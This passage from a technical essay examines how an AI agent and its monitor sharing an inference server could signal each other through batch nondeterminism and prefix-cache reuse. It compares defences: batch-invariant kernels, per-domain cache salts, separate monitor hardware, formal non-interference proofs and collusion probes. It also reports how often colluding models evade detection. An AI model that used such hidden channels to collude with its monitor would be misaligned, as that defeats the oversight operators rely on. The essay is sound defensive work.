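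$$T_{\text{invariant}} = r\,T_{\text{Vosti}} > r\,T_{\text{default}}, \qquad 1.14 \le r \le 2.20$$

Batch invariance made the sessions more than 14% longer in the best case and more than twice as long in the worst. A busier server might slow down less, because four sessions make a very small batch, and Thinking Machines Lab found that its batch-invariant multiplication lost a lot of speed at very small batch sizes. SGLang's deterministic mode was faster than Vosti wherever it supported the model, so vLLM's slowdown isn't the smallest available.

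Batch-invariant kernels may also slow a server indirectly, if its operator has to give up speculative decoding to use them. Many servers use this technique to generate text faster: a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* lists support for speculative decoding as outstanding work, with the remark that it "might be hard".

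An operator can add hardware to keep the same throughput. At SGLang's average slowdown, work that used to need 10 GPUs would need 14.

### Giving each group its own cache

Cache salts work through the labels that vLLM uses to find stored results. The server divides a text into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and computes a label for each block from its tokens and the label of the block before. A salt is an extra value that goes into the first label:

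$$h_1 = H(\text{salt}, b_1), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1}, b_i)$$

Here $b_i$ is the text of block $i$, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any input into a practically unique number. Changing the salt changes the first label and therefore all the others. Two requests with identical text but different salts share no labels, so neither can reuse the other's results.

The salt is optional and set per request, so the operator can choose the groups. The harness, or a gateway in front of the server, should set the salt so that the agents can't choose it. One salt per customer account isn't enough to separate a monitor from an agent, because the two usually belong to the same account. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) recommend one salt per trust domain, a group whose members don't need protection from each other. The agents and their monitor should be in different domains.

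vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes this protection as coming "without compromising performance". That is fair within a group, where reuse continues as before. Between groups, the server has to repeat work that it could have shared.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) compares giving every user a separate cache with a system that lets users share until a pattern of reuse looks suspicious. The sharing system achieved up to 70% more reuse and cut the wait for an answer to begin by up to 30%, so full separation made users wait up to 43% longer ($1/0.7 \approx 1.43$).

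These figures are plausible, but they are maximums and depend on how much users' prompts overlap. The researchers built five workloads from real chat prompts, with 10 users sending 100 requests each. Separate caches performed about as well as a shared one when users mostly repeated their own prompts, but allowed no reuse when users repeated only each other's. Pennas and colleagues cite earlier work on real prompts in which up to 30% of reuse was between different users.

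Agents resemble the users who repeat themselves. Take an agent that sends 50 requests. The first consists of 2,000 tokens of instructions, which it shares with other agents, and each later request adds 1,000 tokens to the one before. Leaving aside the fact that the model wrote some of those tokens itself, the server has to process:

| Arrangement | Tokens for the whole run |
|---|---|
| All agents share a cache, and another has already sent the instructions | 49,000 |
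| Each agent has its own salt | 51,000 |
| No reuse between requests | 1,325,000 |

Giving every agent its own salt adds about 4% to this work, and the duplicate copies of the instructions take up memory. Separating only the monitor adds even less overhead, because its requests normally begin with its own instructions, so it could reuse hardly any of the agents' stored results anyway.

An operator can also turn off all reuse between requests (*Kv cache when disable Prefix Caching*, vLLM forum). This avoids having to decide on groups, but it multiplies the work in the example by 26.

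### Why partial sharing is not enough

Systems such as CacheSolidarity try to keep most of the savings by separating users only when necessary. By the researchers' own measure, it protected about 96% of prompts that contained secrets. That measure covers an outsider guessing the secret of a victim who isn't helping, so it doesn't show how well the system would work against two cooperating models. Pennas and colleagues recommend full separation for operators who need absolute security, and Sun and Xiao found that partial sharing gives no guarantee.

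Sun and Xiao also prove that this is a limit on all such systems. A customer can notice when a request finishes sooner because of work the server did for somebody else, so the benefit is also a signal. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how well customers can tell whether the server has reused other people's work, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). The benefit that one customer can get from the text of $k$ other accounts is then at most of order $k\varepsilon$, which is zero when $\varepsilon = 0$.

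The provider could still save computing work in that case by skipping a calculation and holding back the answer until the calculation would have finished. But it knows only approximately how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add a safety margin, even to steps where it saved no work. Random delays also add a lot of time, because they are effective only if they are at least about ten times as long as the time difference they hide.

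This is a precise version of the conflict between sharing and confinement that Lampson encountered. The conflict matters little for a monitor, which would gain almost nothing from sharing the agents' cache.

### A separate server for the monitor

The November signals passed while the models shared computing resources. If the monitor runs on its own GPUs with its own cache, its requests never enter a batch with the agent's, and neither model can reuse the other's stored work. The operator doesn't have to trust any new kernels and can confirm the separation by checking which machines handle which requests. Two different network addresses don't prove it, because a router may send both to the same GPUs, and several servers may share one cache.

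No published work on these channels includes a price for this arrangement, but its memory requirements give a rough idea of the cost. Pennas and colleagues ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model on two H100 GPUs with 94 gigabytes each. The weights took up 131.5 gigabytes, leaving about 57 for the cache. A separate monitor of that size would need at least two more GPUs. A monitor with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on one much cheaper card, but it may be worse at recognising attacks.

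For a large installation, two GPUs can be less than the cost of batch invariance. Suppose the operator has $N$ GPUs, batch invariance makes each job take $s$ times as long, and a separate monitor needs $m$ GPUs. The separate server is cheaper if

$$m < N(s-1)$$

With $m = 2$ and $s = 1.34$, this holds for six or more GPUs. But the monitor's GPUs would be idle most of the time if it checked only one agent, so it would make better use of them by checking a hundred.

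Running the monitor and the agent on a shared server saves the most money when they have the same weights, but models with the same weights are also the most likely to share blind spots or an unspoken code. If the monitor is a different model, it needs memory for its own weights anyway, so putting it on separate hardware adds less extra cost.

A separate monitor does not isolate the agents from each other. To isolate them as well, an operator can either give each agent its own server, which soon becomes expensive, or use vLLM's two settings on their shared server.

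### Proving that requests cannot interfere

In security research, non-interference is the guarantee that nothing one party does can change what another observes. Testing can find violations but can't rule them out, because a server can combine requests in too many ways to test them all. Proving non-interference requires stating exactly what must stay the same.

Qin and colleagues provide one for the values that a server computes. They call a server deterministic if the same prompt, with the same starting state for the random choice of tokens, always gets bit-for-bit the same scores at every position of the answer. The model and the installation must stay the same, but everything else may vary, including the batch, the contents of the cache, and how the server divides up a long prompt. In symbols, the scores must be a function

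$$\text{scores} = F(W, \text{history})$$

where $W$ stands for the model and installation, and the history is the prompt plus the answer so far. Other requests do not appear in $F$, so they cannot affect the scores.

The proof that Vosti meets this definition has two parts. The first covers the program that schedules requests and manages the cache. It shows that after every step the server takes, each stored key and value equals what the server would get by recomputing that text from the beginning. The second covers the kernels. A checking program compares a request's calculation in an arbitrary batch with the same calculation run alone, and confirms that both perform the same operations on the same inputs in the same order.

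Writing such a proof takes a lot of work. The scheduling part has about 14,000 lines of code and 65,000 lines of proof, although a computer can check the proof in under a minute.

Qin and colleagues also tested Vosti against vLLM and SGLang. For the part of the test that varied the batch, they made 296 comparisons per model and counted how many matched to the last bit:

| Server and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
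|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 | 70 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 | 193 or 242, depending on the kernels |
| SGLang, default | 156 | 81 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 | 206 or 256, depending on the kernels |
| Vosti | 296 | 296 |

vLLM's setting did its job completely on Llama 3.1, which is on the developers' list of validated models. Gemma 3 is not on the list. An operator who wants to use batch invariance for security should therefore choose a validated model and test it on the actual installation. The mismatches aren't necessarily bugs, as Qin and colleagues point out, because the developers built these modes for narrower purposes than the definition covers.

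Vosti's guarantee covers the values in the answers, but not when or in what order they arrive. Vosti runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which excludes many of the largest models. The proof also assumes that the compiler, which translates the kernels for the GPU, works correctly. Determinism doesn't ensure that the answers are correct either, since a server that answered every request with zeros would satisfy the definition.

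Vosti's kernel checker examines the order of addition, which Küchler and colleagues' labelling tool does not cover. For cache separation, Pennas and colleagues prove a non-interference theorem about what an attacker can learn from cache reuse. The theorem holds only under certain conditions, and they note that removing those conditions would turn their system back into one with separate caches.

### Prevention compared with detection

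All of these measures remove a route between models. An operator could instead leave the server alone and look for signs that models are colluding. Reading their messages, the obvious method, can catch only a small share of collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* simulated committees with colluding members. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's secret goal. Even a program that knew every member's public position caught only 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

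Probes read the model's internal calculations instead, but they mostly detected the instruction to collude. Researchers rate a probe by the probability that it scores a random colluder above a random non-colluder, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One published probe got 0.46 at separating colluders from agents that received the same instruction but refused. The paper's own best probe got 1.00 on this comparison, but 0.61 once the researchers removed the instruction from the text.

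There was some evidence that a model's internal activity does reflect its decision. A probe trained on agents' free choices scored 0.73 without the instruction. When the researchers trained the secret goal into the model's weights, making the instruction unnecessary, the probes scored 0.995. This is promising for models with a hidden goal. However, the agents in these tests were debating in a committee, and nobody has published a test of probes on models that signal through a server.

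The free-choice probe would be hard to rely on alone, because it catches only 45% of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one in 1,000 groups of agents colluded, a test of 100,000 groups would catch 45 of the 100 colluding groups and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 4% of the alarms would be real.

Prevention doesn't require knowing what a model intends, and an operator can test it by measuring whether results still change with the batch. Probes don't depend on the route a signal takes. However, they require access to the model's internal activity, which an operator has on its own server but not through a commercial service. It makes sense to close the known routes first and use probes as an additional check.

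### Who needs the settings

The settings matter most to operators who rely on the models being independent for safety. The clearest example is a monitor that can block an agent capable of serious damage, such as one that can change production systems or move money. The operator should give the monitor its own server or, if that isn't possible, use both settings. Researchers who test whether isolated agents collude should take the same precautions, because an unnoticed channel between the agents could spoil the results.

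A company that serves many customers has a different problem, because customers may want to protect their prompts from each other. The standard solution is to use separate caches. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation, Amazon by account and Google by project. Anthropic recently moved from organisations to workspaces, which are smaller, so a customer could put a monitor in a separate workspace.

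Many operators can reasonably leave both settings off. Someone who runs a chatbot at home has nobody to isolate. Agents that already share a forum or a folder gain nothing from a hidden route, unless a monitor on the same server is supposed to be independent of them. If a person reviews every consequential action, a colluding monitor can do much less harm. For operators who have a monitor but low stakes, a salt is worth having because it adds so little overhead, but batch invariance may not be.

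### Should they be on by default?

The best argument for making the safe option the default is that defaults mainly affect people who don't know about the risk, since anyone who does can change the setting. An operator who adds a monitor to an existing server may never have heard of batch invariance, and wouldn't learn from vLLM's page on it that it has anything to do with monitors.

OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), the official entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, also rates the cache problem as minor, at 2.6 out of 10. The rating assumes a stranger trying to learn something from response times, and it scores the effect on the system's integrity as zero. That score is reasonable for the original problem but would be badly wrong for a monitor that lets attacks through. The entry lists versions before 0.9.0 as affected, but installing a newer version doesn't by itself separate anyone's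 cache, because salts are optional.

The argument against turning on batch invariance for all vLLM users is that few of them need the protection. Many would find their servers slower by a third or more, and some would have models or hardware that it doesn't support. Users might switch it off without reading why it was there, or move to faster serving software that lacks it.

vLLM's developers already treat features differently according to the risk. vLLM's *Security* explains that connections to outside tools and certain kinds of plug-in stay off until the operator enables them. By contrast, communication between the machines in a cluster is insecure by default, and the operator has to put them on an isolated network. Salts resemble the network in that the right setting depends on who is supposed to be separate from whom, which the server can't work out for itself. A random salt for every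 request would be safe without any such knowledge, but it would end reuse altogether.

The developers could reasonably choose different defaults for the two settings. Leaving batch invariance off is defensible while it is in beta and adds this much overhead. Shared caching is harder to defend on a server with several customers, since the large commercial services already keep their customers' caches separate. On those servers, vLLM could refuse requests without a salt, so the operator would have to decide once which requests can share a cache. The developers could also easily add a sentence about monitors to the batch-invariance page.
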